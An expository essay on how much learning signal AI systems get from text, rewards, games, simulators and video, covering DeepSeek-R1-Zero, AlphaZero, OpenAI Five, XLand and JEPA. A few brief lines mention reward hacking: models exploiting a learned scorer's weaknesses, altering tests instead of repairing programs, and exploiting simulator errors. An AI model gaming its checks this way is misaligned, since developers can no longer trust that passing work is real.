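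From this, Schulman estimates that the gap is roughly a factor of 1,000 per token when rollouts are thousands of tokens long. He also counts the bits in whole training runs. His team trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. To test whether learning so little information requires training all the weights, they froze the model and trained a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. The smallest adapter, with 3 million weights, learned as well as the full model did.

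### What a bit is worth

Both writers say these figures are upper limits. A model may learn much less than the feedback contains, and Ord points out that a higher limit for prediction doesn't guarantee that the model learns more.

Much of the loss on text is also noise, the unavoidable $E$ in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Training still adjusts the weights towards whatever the writer happened to choose, and noise makes up a larger share of the loss as a model improves. If nine tenths of the loss in the worked example were noise, the document would provide 1,000 useful bits instead of 10,000. That would still be 1,000 times what the rollout provides, so noise alone can't explain the success of reinforcement learning.

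The value of the information probably matters more. Ord's example of a nearly worthless bit is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. For someone who wants working programs, it is nearly always worth knowing whether a program works. Next-token prediction spreads its corrections over everything in a text, from spelling to the author's favourite phrases, and only a few of them bear on whether a solution is correct. A reward for correct solutions carries very little information, but all of it concerns what the developer wants. On that task, the corrections from prediction may mostly cancel out as noise, while those from rewards keep pushing the same way.

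This would explain why training a model on its own successful rollouts by next-token prediction reportedly works worse than reinforcement learning. Next-token prediction provides a correction for every token, so judging by bits alone, it should do much better. The explanation also fits the fact that reinforcement learning can visibly improve a language model within tens of updates, far too few for pretraining to achieve much.

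The count of bits leaves out the work of finding a good answer. Suppose a model would write a correct proof once in a million attempts. Reading such a proof gives it about 20 bits, enough to pick out one case in a million. Finding the proof by trial and error takes about a million rollouts, so each rollout yields only a tiny fraction of a bit. When the proof is already on a web page, the developer needs only the compute for the model to read it. Text is an efficient source of signal partly because its writers have already done much of the search.

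Developers could also try to get more out of each rollout. Schulman stresses that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. A system that also learned to predict what it would observe while acting could learn far more, although this amounts to adding self-supervised learning to reinforcement learning. Developers could also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. In the toy experiment, rewarding guesses close to the number made learning much slower. The network needed 7,004 tries for a range of 10 and never learned ranges of 100 or more within the limit of 10,000 tries. The author attributes this to the network settling for close guesses. Similarly, DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score reasoning because models learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses during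 long training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no worked solutions to imitate. That model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. R1-Zero is the clearest public case of what reinforcement learning can add after pretraining on text.

In each of 10,400 steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. A program rewarded correct final answers, and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. It did not otherwise score the reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

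On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7% when the team combined many answers to each problem. During training, the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often while doing so.

Schulman counts 5.3 million rollouts in this run. At one bit each, they supplied 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte, and the format reward might have doubled that at most. At one bit per token, the pretraining text supplied 14.8 trillion bits, nearly 3 million times as many as the rollouts. Reinforcement learning was also a small part of the total work. Even if the rollouts averaged 12,000 tokens, which is probably too high because the early ones were short, they came to 64 billion tokens, about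 0.4% of the pretraining text.

Two thirds of a megabyte is too little to teach a network algebra, English and programming, but it may be enough to change how often the network uses methods it already has. Choosing among 1,000 known ways to approach a problem takes only about 10 bits, however much text it took to learn them. The signal also depended on the base model's starting accuracy. At 15.6%, a rollout can carry up to about 0.6 bits, and all 16 answers in a group would fail only about 7% of the time if every question were equally hard. If the base model had solved none of the training questions, the same 5.3 million rollouts would have taught it nothing.

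DeepSeek gives much the same explanation. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the report, conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. But DeepSeek found that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore owe part of its potential to other AI systems' reasoning, so it isn't a pure test of what human text provides.

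*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, added to a model with 7 billion weights. The model reached 91%, within 5% of what training all the weights achieved. Updates that small didn't work for supervised learning, which trains on written solutions. A method for solving word problems can't fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had one. However, the base was an instruction-trained model from the Qwen2.5 family, which Schulman's team avoided in some of its own experiments because the family's pretraining data is known to improve its mathematics. The result may not carry over to harder problems or to models trained on less mathematics.

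This is also why developers now often add a stage, sometimes called mid-training, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model trains by prediction on examples that resemble the target task, such as records of an agent using a computer, which are rare in ordinary web text. Once the model succeeds at the task some of the time, it can learn from rewards.

### How far rewards can go

If reinforcement learning mostly refines what pretraining provides, its returns might shrink as developers do more of it. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates how quickly, using charts OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. On the AIME, letting the model write 100 times as much text before answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to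 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

Ord argues that the early gains from scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by less than a tenth. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total by 5.5.

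Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind the 10,000-fold figure is limited. The figure depends on slopes read off a few points on a company's charts, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In a much smaller-scale comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as the one DeepSeek used. The amount of computation needed to learn from rewards is therefore much less certain than the number of bits rewards can carry.

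Ord suspects the shortage of bits will mainly cause a lack of breadth. By training GPT-3 on web text, its developers unintentionally trained it on fashion advice, the politics of the Ming dynasty and Harry Potter fan fiction. An improvement on one subject usually came with improvements on many others. With reinforcement learning, developers choose the tasks, and he expects the gains to stay closer to those tasks.

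R1-Zero is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. It followed precise instructions correctly only 46.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the finished R1 model, which had further training for general use. But base models are poor at following instructions, so R1-Zero's low score may only reflect training it hadn't yet received. R1-Zero also scored 75.8% on graduate-level science questions, higher than the finished model's 71.5%. This is weak evidence of breadth, because DeepSeek's reasoning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions on subjects such as chemistry and biology.

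## Games and simulated environments

A game program can generate training data without human labelling. It computes the result of each action, keeps exact score and restarts when the game ends, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. In a two-player game, an agent can also practise against copies of itself. Its opponent is then always about as good as it is, so its chance of winning stays near one half, where the outcome gives the most information.

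Between 2017 and 2021, DeepMind and OpenAI used these advantages at very large scale. Their agents beat the strongest human or computer players at several hard games, but none could do anything outside the software it had trained in.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without seeing any human games, starting from random weights and the rules of each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For any position, its network gives a probability for each possible move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

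Before each move, the program searches. It plays out 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These are usually better than the network's first guess because the search has looked ahead. Training then lowers

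$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The first term trains the network to predict the result, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term is the loss from next-token prediction with one change: the target is a set of probabilities over all the moves instead of a single true token.

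Like a language model trained on text, AlphaZero had a detailed target to learn from at every step. If, for example, its network gives two moves 50% each and the search sends 600 of its 800 simulations through the first, training pulls the network towards 75% and 25%, whoever goes on to win. That correction carries about 0.19 bits of information. Over a game of 80 moves, corrections of this size would add up to about 15 bits, while the result alone (win, draw or loss) carries at most 1.6. In chess, AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions from 44 million games.

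AlphaZero trained on answers that its search computed from the rules of the game, not on answers written by people. Computing them took most of the hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the games and only 64 newer-generation chips to train the network. After nine hours of training in chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against the champion program Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

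*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't take in a Go position because its input is an 8-by-8 board.

### Why most tasks don't allow search

This kind of search requires a program to try an action, see exactly what follows, undo it and try another, hundreds of times per decision. The program also needs a list of possible actions and a rule for scoring outcomes. A salesperson choosing how to word an email has none of these. Nobody can calculate how the customer would answer each of 800 drafts, and the salesperson can't take back a draft once the customer has read it. Formal mathematics comes much closer to meeting these requirements, because a proof checker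 applies exact rules to every step.

Many video games are already too complicated for search. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero and sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that had to choose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions about 20,000 times a game. It did no search. It learned from rewards by playing against itself, using a policy gradient method in the same family as the one DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero.

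The result of such a long game is weak evidence of how good any one action was. The team therefore used their knowledge of the game to write a reward that also counted events along the way, such as collecting resources or a character's death. They scripted some decisions, including the order in which heroes buy items. They gave the network lists of game data instead of the picture on the screen, because drawing every frame would have taken many times more computation.

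In April 2019, two months after GPT-2 appeared, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. OpenAI (2019) reported that the system had by then played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months.

Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about $6.7\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. By the $6ND$ formula, pretraining GPT-3 took about $3.2\times10^{23}$, only five times as much. The OpenAI Five figure also leaves out the computation needed to run the games and choose the actions, and covers only about 30% of the cost. With compute not so far from GPT-3's, OpenAI got an excellent Dota player. Some of that compute went on changes to the system and the game during training. A new agent trained from scratch on the finished setup needed a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games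 against the original.

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed its training, so OpenAI tried 25. After several weeks, it was playing the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. It was therefore hard to predict how much training more heroes would require, even within one game. OpenAI also acknowledged that learning from this much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation, although it had used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block.

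### AlphaStar and human replays

StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army, allows roughly $10^{26}$ choices at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why practice alone was unlikely to be enough. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse when it first tries aircraft, and it would have to find a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance before aircraft improved its play.

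DeepMind first trained its agent, AlphaStar, to predict the next action in recordings of human games, much as a language model predicts the next token. This alone put it above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning over 44 days then raised it above 99.8% of ranked players. The agents trained in a league, where some trained only to find weaknesses in the others, because plain self-play can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In an earlier version, which played one of the three races on one map, each agent had up to 200 years of practice in 14 days, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

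Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the human games mattered. The agent was rated 1,540 with all the uses of human data, 936 with imitation alone, and 149 with reinforcement learning but no human data, which is well below the weakest opponent built into the game. These were smaller experiments, on one map and with at most 10 billion steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. But the results fit what happened with language models, where training on records of what people did made the model capable enough to learn from rewards.

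AlphaZero shows that records of human play aren't always necessary. After eight hours of training in Go, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had started from human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero didn't need human games because it had exact rules and could search, which let it generate its own good examples.

### XLand

DeepMind next tried to make agents less narrow. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a game generator that creates 3D worlds with ramps, platforms and loose objects, and makes up a goal for each player. The objects come in three colours and four shapes. Goals combine a few relations, such as being near something, standing on it, seeing it or holding it, and their opposites. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The generator can create hide and seek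 just by rewarding one player for seeing the other, and the other for not being seen.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, covering 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps per two minutes, that is about 850 years of play. Training on a fixed mixture of tasks didn't work, so the system had to keep generating new ones that were neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent.

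The resulting agents could play games they had never seen, including hide and seek and capture the flag. They scored in every test task that a person could solve, though scoring required meeting the goal for only one step. They could also learn a new complex task with 100 million more training steps, while agents that started from scratch often couldn't learn it. DeepMind's computers ran those steps in about 30 minutes, but a person playing at normal speed would need five months.

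Of these projects, DeepMind's XLand came closest to broad competence. According to DeepMind, only the agent's network and what the environment can express limit how far such learning can go. But XLand can't express prices, promises or human language, because its millions of tasks are all about moving around and arranging twelve kinds of object.

### Universe and World of Bits

XLand's developers had to write their world themselves. OpenAI's Universe, released five years earlier, could turn existing programs into training environments without access to their code. This was promising because people had already written a great deal of software for their own purposes, just as they had written web pages. Kaufman (2016) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Virtual World, Google Opens DeepMind Lab* that OpenAI was also talking to Microsoft about adding its Minecraft platform.

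OpenAI later marked Universe as deprecated and pointed users to Retro, a library for older video games. It gave no reason in the notice, but Universe had some clear difficulties. The programs ran in real time, so collecting 250 years of experience a day, as OpenAI Five did, would have taken a huge number of copies. Ordinary software also rarely has a built-in score. A spreadsheet program doesn't measure whether a budget is sensible, so somebody has to write a scoring rule for each task. Even then, Karpathy's problem would remain, because random key presses would almost never earn a reward.

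World of Bits, a 2017 project by Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy, Linxi Fan, Jonathan Hernandez and Percy Liang, tried the same approach with the web. The team wrote about a hundred small artificial pages with instructions such as clicking a certain button or choosing a date. They also made tasks, such as booking a flight, from real websites, and paid people online to write questions that an agent could answer by using a website.

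Real websites make poor simulators because they change from day to day, nobody can reset them, and a wrong click might buy a plane ticket. The team therefore recorded the traffic between the browser and the site and replayed it during training, but a replayed site can only answer requests that somebody has already made. Agents that learned first from human demonstrations and then from rewards could do many of the simpler tasks but remained well behind people. The agents also started without any knowledge of language, so an instruction to find the cheapest flight to Boston meant nothing to them until training connected those words with particular clicks.

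### What the builders put in

Simulators do very well on two of the four tests because they provide unlimited experience and their objective can push an agent past the best human players. AlphaZero rediscovered the most popular human chess openings without seeing any of them, then beat a program stronger than any person. Training a model only to predict human moves does much less to push it past human play.

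The amount of computation needed to produce a learning signal depends on the game. If a program can search the game, it can work out a detailed answer for every move, but this takes a lot of computation. Otherwise, the agent has to learn from rewards, which provide far less information per FLOP than text does.

The greatest weakness of simulators is their limited content. Berner and colleagues say that the logic of Dota 2 runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. At 40 bytes a line, half a million lines would come to 20 megabytes. The roughly 4 trillion tokens of distinct English text in Common Crawl come to about 16 terabytes, nearly a million times as much. This comparison understates what a game can teach, because the rules of chess fit on a few pages and people have spent centuries working out what follows from them. But all of those consequences are about chess. Similarly, another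 45,000 years of playing Dota 2 would teach an agent nothing about subjects outside the game, such as tenancy law.

Developers of a general simulator would have to program each subject separately, including what happens after each action and how to score it. To simulate a hospital ward usefully, they would first have to find out how patients respond to drugs, how nurses hand over at the end of a shift, and what relatives ask. People had already written about hospitals, tenancy law and most other subjects on the web, so web text gave developers material on all of them at once.

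### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, see training on text as only a stage in AI development. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that training on human data gave language models a "sweeping level of generality". But they expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, because a system that imitates people can't easily discover what nobody knows yet. They also accept that agents from the era of simulation never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended real world. They propose agents that act in the real world over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as whether a person's health improves.

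Sutton is also more sceptical about text as a starting point. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports a talk in which he showed a video of a baby crawling around and examining its toys, and said that AI needs data from experience rather than static data. In an interview that September, which Dwarkesh Patel published under a title calling language models a dead end, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen, so the model has no goal in the world and nothing to check its predictions against.

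This view is consistent with Sutton's best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay argues that the biggest advances in AI have come from systems that use massive computation and little built-in human knowledge. Sutton holds that language models have a great deal of human knowledge built in, because they are trained on text that people wrote. AlphaGo is the best precedent for his view, since the version that started from human games was surpassed by one that didn't.

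The AlphaGo example depends on search, however, and an agent that gives health advice can't try 800 treatments on the same patient and undo all but one. In StarCraft, where search wasn't available, removing the human data ruined the agent. Silver and Sutton's own example of progress, DeepMind's AlphaProof, also began with human work, learning from about 100,000 formal proofs before generating 100 million more by reinforcement learning. This supports their claim that experience can add far more than people supplied, but it isn't evidence that experience could have replaced the first stage.

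Another part of the argument is that human data is running out. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) even says that developers have already exhausted what people have put online. Published figures don't support this, since the largest disclosed training run used only about a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate of usable text. Silver and Sutton claim, more cautiously, that progress from human data alone is slowing, which fits the growing use of reinforcement learning since 2024.

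Their main prediction is about where future abilities will come from, and it could be right even though general ability came from text first. Sutton's stronger claim, that imitation is the wrong place to start, fits the record so far less well. Every broadly competent system has started by predicting human data, and the agents that started from nothing have been confined to their simulators. He could correctly answer that nobody has yet found the right way to learn from experience, but that gives no reason to expect that such a method would have worked by 2020. Investors are funding the search for one. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round of reportedly about a billion dollars.

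### Bought tasks and generated worlds

Developers have since returned to Universe's idea with language models as the agents, buying or building tasks set in simulated software. A task might include a copy of an online shop with invented customers, an instruction to refund an order and write to the buyer, and a program that checks the shop's database afterwards. Unlike Universe's agents, the model can already interpret the instruction, including what a refund is, and succeeds often enough to learn from the reward. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Start-ups such as Mechanize specialise in building them.

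Creating a wide variety of tasks is still expensive. If a task costs $1,000 to write and check, a million tasks cost a billion dollars. XLand generated 3.4 million tasks automatically, but they all involved coloured blocks. Scoring varied tasks is also less exact than scoring chess. A model trained to repair a program may learn to alter the test instead, so someone has to find and close such loopholes.

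A neural network can also provide breadth by generating the simulator itself. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a 3D world that a user can move through. It produces 24 frames a second, and the world stays consistent for a few minutes. Nobody has to program the scenery or the physics, so it could in principle provide a far wider range of places than XLand. DeepMind presented it partly as a way to train agents and tested one of its own agents in it. In January 2026, Google opened a prototype to some paying subscribers and limited each session to 60 seconds.

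Generated worlds lack much of what made simulators attractive. The network has to compute every frame, which takes far more computation than updating a chessboard. It produces no score, so somebody still has to decide what counts as success. It only approximates physics from its training data, and an agent that practises there for long enough may learn to exploit the errors. DeepMind says that agents can take only a limited range of actions in Genie 3, and that the model has trouble simulating several agents that interact. The first Genie model, from 2024, learned from recordings of people playing platform games. The variety in a generated world therefore comes from recorded video and is limited by how much a network can learn from watching it.

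## Video

Video has much of the variety that games lack, because people film surgery, traffic, weddings and bicycle repairs, while a simulator contains only what its developers programmed. Video also takes up far more storage than text, so if the amount of data were all that mattered, broad competence should have come from video.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun worked on video prediction for years in the belief that "if we can do video, we can do everything". His best-known argument for it compares a language model with a small child. In the 2024 interview recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put a model's training text at about $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2\times10^{13}$ bytes. A person reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the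 optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 20\times10^{6} \text{ bytes} \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concludes that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it, not from language.

He has since changed the numbers. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report on a talk he gave in Paris, he now puts all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at roughly $10^{14}$ bytes each. This implies that the child takes in less than 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of the earlier rate. The child no longer has a 50-fold lead, although it is still striking that one child might match all the text on the internet.

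Both versions count raw bytes, so the child's total includes thousands of views of the same kitchen wall, while the text total includes only what people thought worth writing down. When Fridman objected that language is already compressed, LeCun agreed but replied that redundancy is an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find, and there are more of them in what people see than in what they write.

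Counting in tokens reverses the comparison. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University that LeCun co-wrote, samples video at one frame a second and shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. With one token for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, a frame takes 256 tokens, so the child's 16,000 hours come to about 15 billion tokens, a twentieth of GPT-3's training text. One frame a second misses most movement, but even 24 frames a second would give only about 350 billion tokens, far below LeCun's $10^{13}$ for text. On this count, a child learns from much less data than a language model. That fits LeCun's view that children learn in a better way, but it undercuts the argument that language models fall short because they get too little data.

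Another difficulty is that children born blind learn to talk, count and reason without the visual data. LeCun could answer that they learn about the world through touch and hearing. That would mean contact with the world matters more than the amount of visual data.

### The stock of images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much image and video data exists in text-equivalent tokens. They started from an earlier finding that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text. Image-processing networks often use hundreds of tokens per image, but much of that is probably redundant, so the researchers chose a value in between, about 30. People take roughly one to two trillion photographs a year, which comes to a few hundred trillion tokens over ten years.

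The researchers counted each second of video as one image. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They put ten years of uploads at 100 trillion tokens, then divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to estimate the total for all sites.

| Source | Estimated stock (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Text on the searchable web | 510 |
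| All text online, including private messages | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

The video estimate looks too low on the paper's own assumptions. A trillion seconds of video a year for ten years at 30 tokens a second is 300 trillion tokens, not 100 trillion, which would bring the total for all sites to about 4,000 trillion. That is around eight times the text on the searchable web, before adjusting either for quality.

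The gap is far larger in bytes. If a second of compressed video takes 300 kilobytes, ten years of YouTube uploads come to about 3 billion gigabytes, roughly 1,500 times as much as the searchable text. Video could therefore be slightly or vastly larger than text, depending on how much of each frame is worth learning. Epoch's figure of 30 tokens a second is a rough guess, and its researchers suggest that the useful part of many videos may be the speech, which is at most 4 or 5 tokens a second.

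Video is also much easier to produce than text. Factories made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce over 1,000 times as much video as is now online, though most of it would show little of interest.

### Why the extra bytes teach less

Each frame of a video mostly repeats the one before. A one-minute video of a quiet kitchen at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, but the first shows most of what appears in the rest. A network can predict each later frame quite well by copying the previous one and shifting a few edges, without learning what a kettle is for. Prediction needs regularities, as LeCun says, but once a network has learned one, more examples of it change the weights very little.

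Much of what changes in a video is unpredictable. In LeCun's example, a camera pans across a room, and a system might predict that a wall will come into view, but not the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. A language model's next token is uncertain too, but the model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A small colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which have too many possible combinations to list a probability for each.

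Older video models avoided this problem by predicting a single frame and measuring the squared error in each pixel. Suppose a white ball (value 1) that fills one pixel is equally likely to roll left or right on a black floor (value 0). If the model draws the ball on the left, its error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, when both pixels are wrong, for an average of 1. If it draws a grey ball in both places, the error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training therefore favours the grey blur, even though it never occurs in the real video. A language model would instead give "left" and "right" 50% each, for a loss of one bit.

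Newer models avoid the blur by using diffusion. Training mixes a real frame with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the mixture back to the frame. To make a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and moves in that direction in small steps, so it produces one possible picture rather than an average of several. This has made generated video look far better. But training still rewards the model for getting the carpet right as well as the people, which is Levine's complaint about the camera at the window.

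Video also leaves out most of the actions and reasons behind what it shows. Dashcam footage doesn't record how far the driver pressed the brake, and footage of an operation doesn't record why the surgeon stopped cutting. A written account often gives the reason, because the writer wanted readers to understand it.

Finally, video takes far more compute to process than its transcript. At Tong and colleagues' rate, an hour of video at one frame a second takes about 920,000 tokens, while an hour of speech at 150 words a minute takes about 11,000 as text. Processing the pictures of an hour-long lecture therefore takes about 80 times as much compute as processing the transcript, which contains most of what the lecturer wanted to teach. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would have covered 37 years of footage, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion would cover about seven weeks of YouTube uploads.

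### Recovering the actions

In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to fill in missing actions for at least one game, the building game Minecraft. They called the method Video PreTraining, or VPT. There is a huge supply of recorded Minecraft play online, but the recordings show the screen and not the keys the player pressed.

The team paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded both the screen and the controls. They used these recordings to train a network to infer which keys and mouse movements led from one frame to the next. This is much easier than playing well, because the network can also use later frames. If the character is in the air in the next few frames, the player probably pressed jump. The network then labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and the team trained a model with about half a billion weights to predict each action from the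 frames before it.

The resulting agent could chop down trees and craft a table, a sequence that takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 1,000 actions. After further training by reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Skilled players need more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions to make one. An agent that began the same reinforcement learning with random weights achieved almost nothing.

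VPT worked for the same reason as pretraining on text: it turned records that people had made for each other into next-step predictions, and the resulting model succeeded often enough to learn from rewards. But 70,000 hours of play at 20 frames a second contain only about 5 billion actions, all of them in Minecraft. That is a sixtieth of the number of tokens in GPT-3's training run. The labelling also relied on the game's small, fixed set of controls, and no such set exists for the actions in, for example, a wedding video. Robotics researchers face this problem when they try to train robots on film of people.

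### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun's answer to unpredictable detail is not to predict it. He calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns a video into a list of numbers, its features. A second network, the predictor, sees the features of a video with parts hidden and has to predict the features of the complete one:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(E(\tilde{x})) - \bar{E}(x) \rVert$$

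Here $x$ is the complete video, $\tilde{x}$ is the version with parts hidden, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder. The loss doesn't compare pixels, so if the leaves on a tree flutter at random, the encoder can leave their exact positions out of its features, and the predictor doesn't have to predict them.

Training can fail if the encoder produces the same numbers for every video, because the predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero. LeCun calls this collapse. One remedy is to show the system pairs of different images and push their features apart. Meta's newer models avoid collapse without such pairs. Meta trains only the encoder that sees the damaged input and updates its copy to follow it.

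Meta's V-JEPA is trained on video with the same region of the picture hidden for about 16 frames. Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was his team's first system to learn features good enough for a simple classifier to recognise which action a video shows. Early results also suggested that it could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, a team led from Meta, tested this by showing the model pairs of possible and impossible videos and checking which one it predicted less well. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, while models that predict pixels did little better than chance.

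This is good evidence that predicting features can teach a system something about objects that predicting pixels does not. LeCun has left Meta to develop the approach at a new company, AMI, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round. However, spotting impossible videos, which infants can also do, is very far from broad competence. Meta trained the successor model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. It became good at recognising and anticipating actions, but it could answer questions about videos only after the team connected it to a language model.

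LeCun's explanation of JEPA also accounts for the success of text. He told Fridman that language models can predict words directly because language is already somewhat abstract and has lost much of the unpredictable detail. In his account, JEPA has to learn to remove such detail from video, as writers do when they put things into words.

### A game of Go in pictures

VideoWorld, released in January 2025 by a group that included researchers at ByteDance, tested whether a network could learn rules and planning from video alone. Zhongwei Ren and colleagues turned games of Go on a small 9-by-9 board into videos and trained a model to predict the next frame. To play, the model generates a picture of the board with a new stone on it. It learned without text or rewards and did no search.

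The team reported that a model with 300 million weights played at the level of a 5-dan professional on their benchmark. Predicting frames alone wasn't enough to reach that level, so they added a component that compresses the changes across several future frames into a short code, which improved play considerably. They also trained the model on simulated robot arms, where it performed nearly as well as systems that had access to the recorded actions.

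VideoWorld shows that a network can learn to plan from formats other than text. But its Go videos contain no irrelevant detail. Each frame shows the whole state of the game, each change is a deliberate move, and the board could just as well be written as a line of characters. People invented Go, as they invented writing, so they had done much of the interpretation before the network saw the videos. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a network could learn to plan from a film of a street.

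### Tests of physical laws

If video teaches any subject better than text, it should be physics. Bingyi Kang and colleagues, also at ByteDance, tested this in 2024 with simple simulated videos of balls moving at a constant speed, falling or colliding. Because they had written the simulator, they knew exactly what should happen. Their models learned to predict new videos almost perfectly when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the range of the training data. Outside that range the models failed, and making the models and datasets larger didn't help.

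The failures showed that the models copied whichever training examples looked closest instead of learning a rule, such as constant velocity, that would have covered all of these cases. Models trained without medium speeds tended to make a ball moving at medium speed go fast or slow. They also gave more weight to colour than to shape, so a model trained on red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a blue square.

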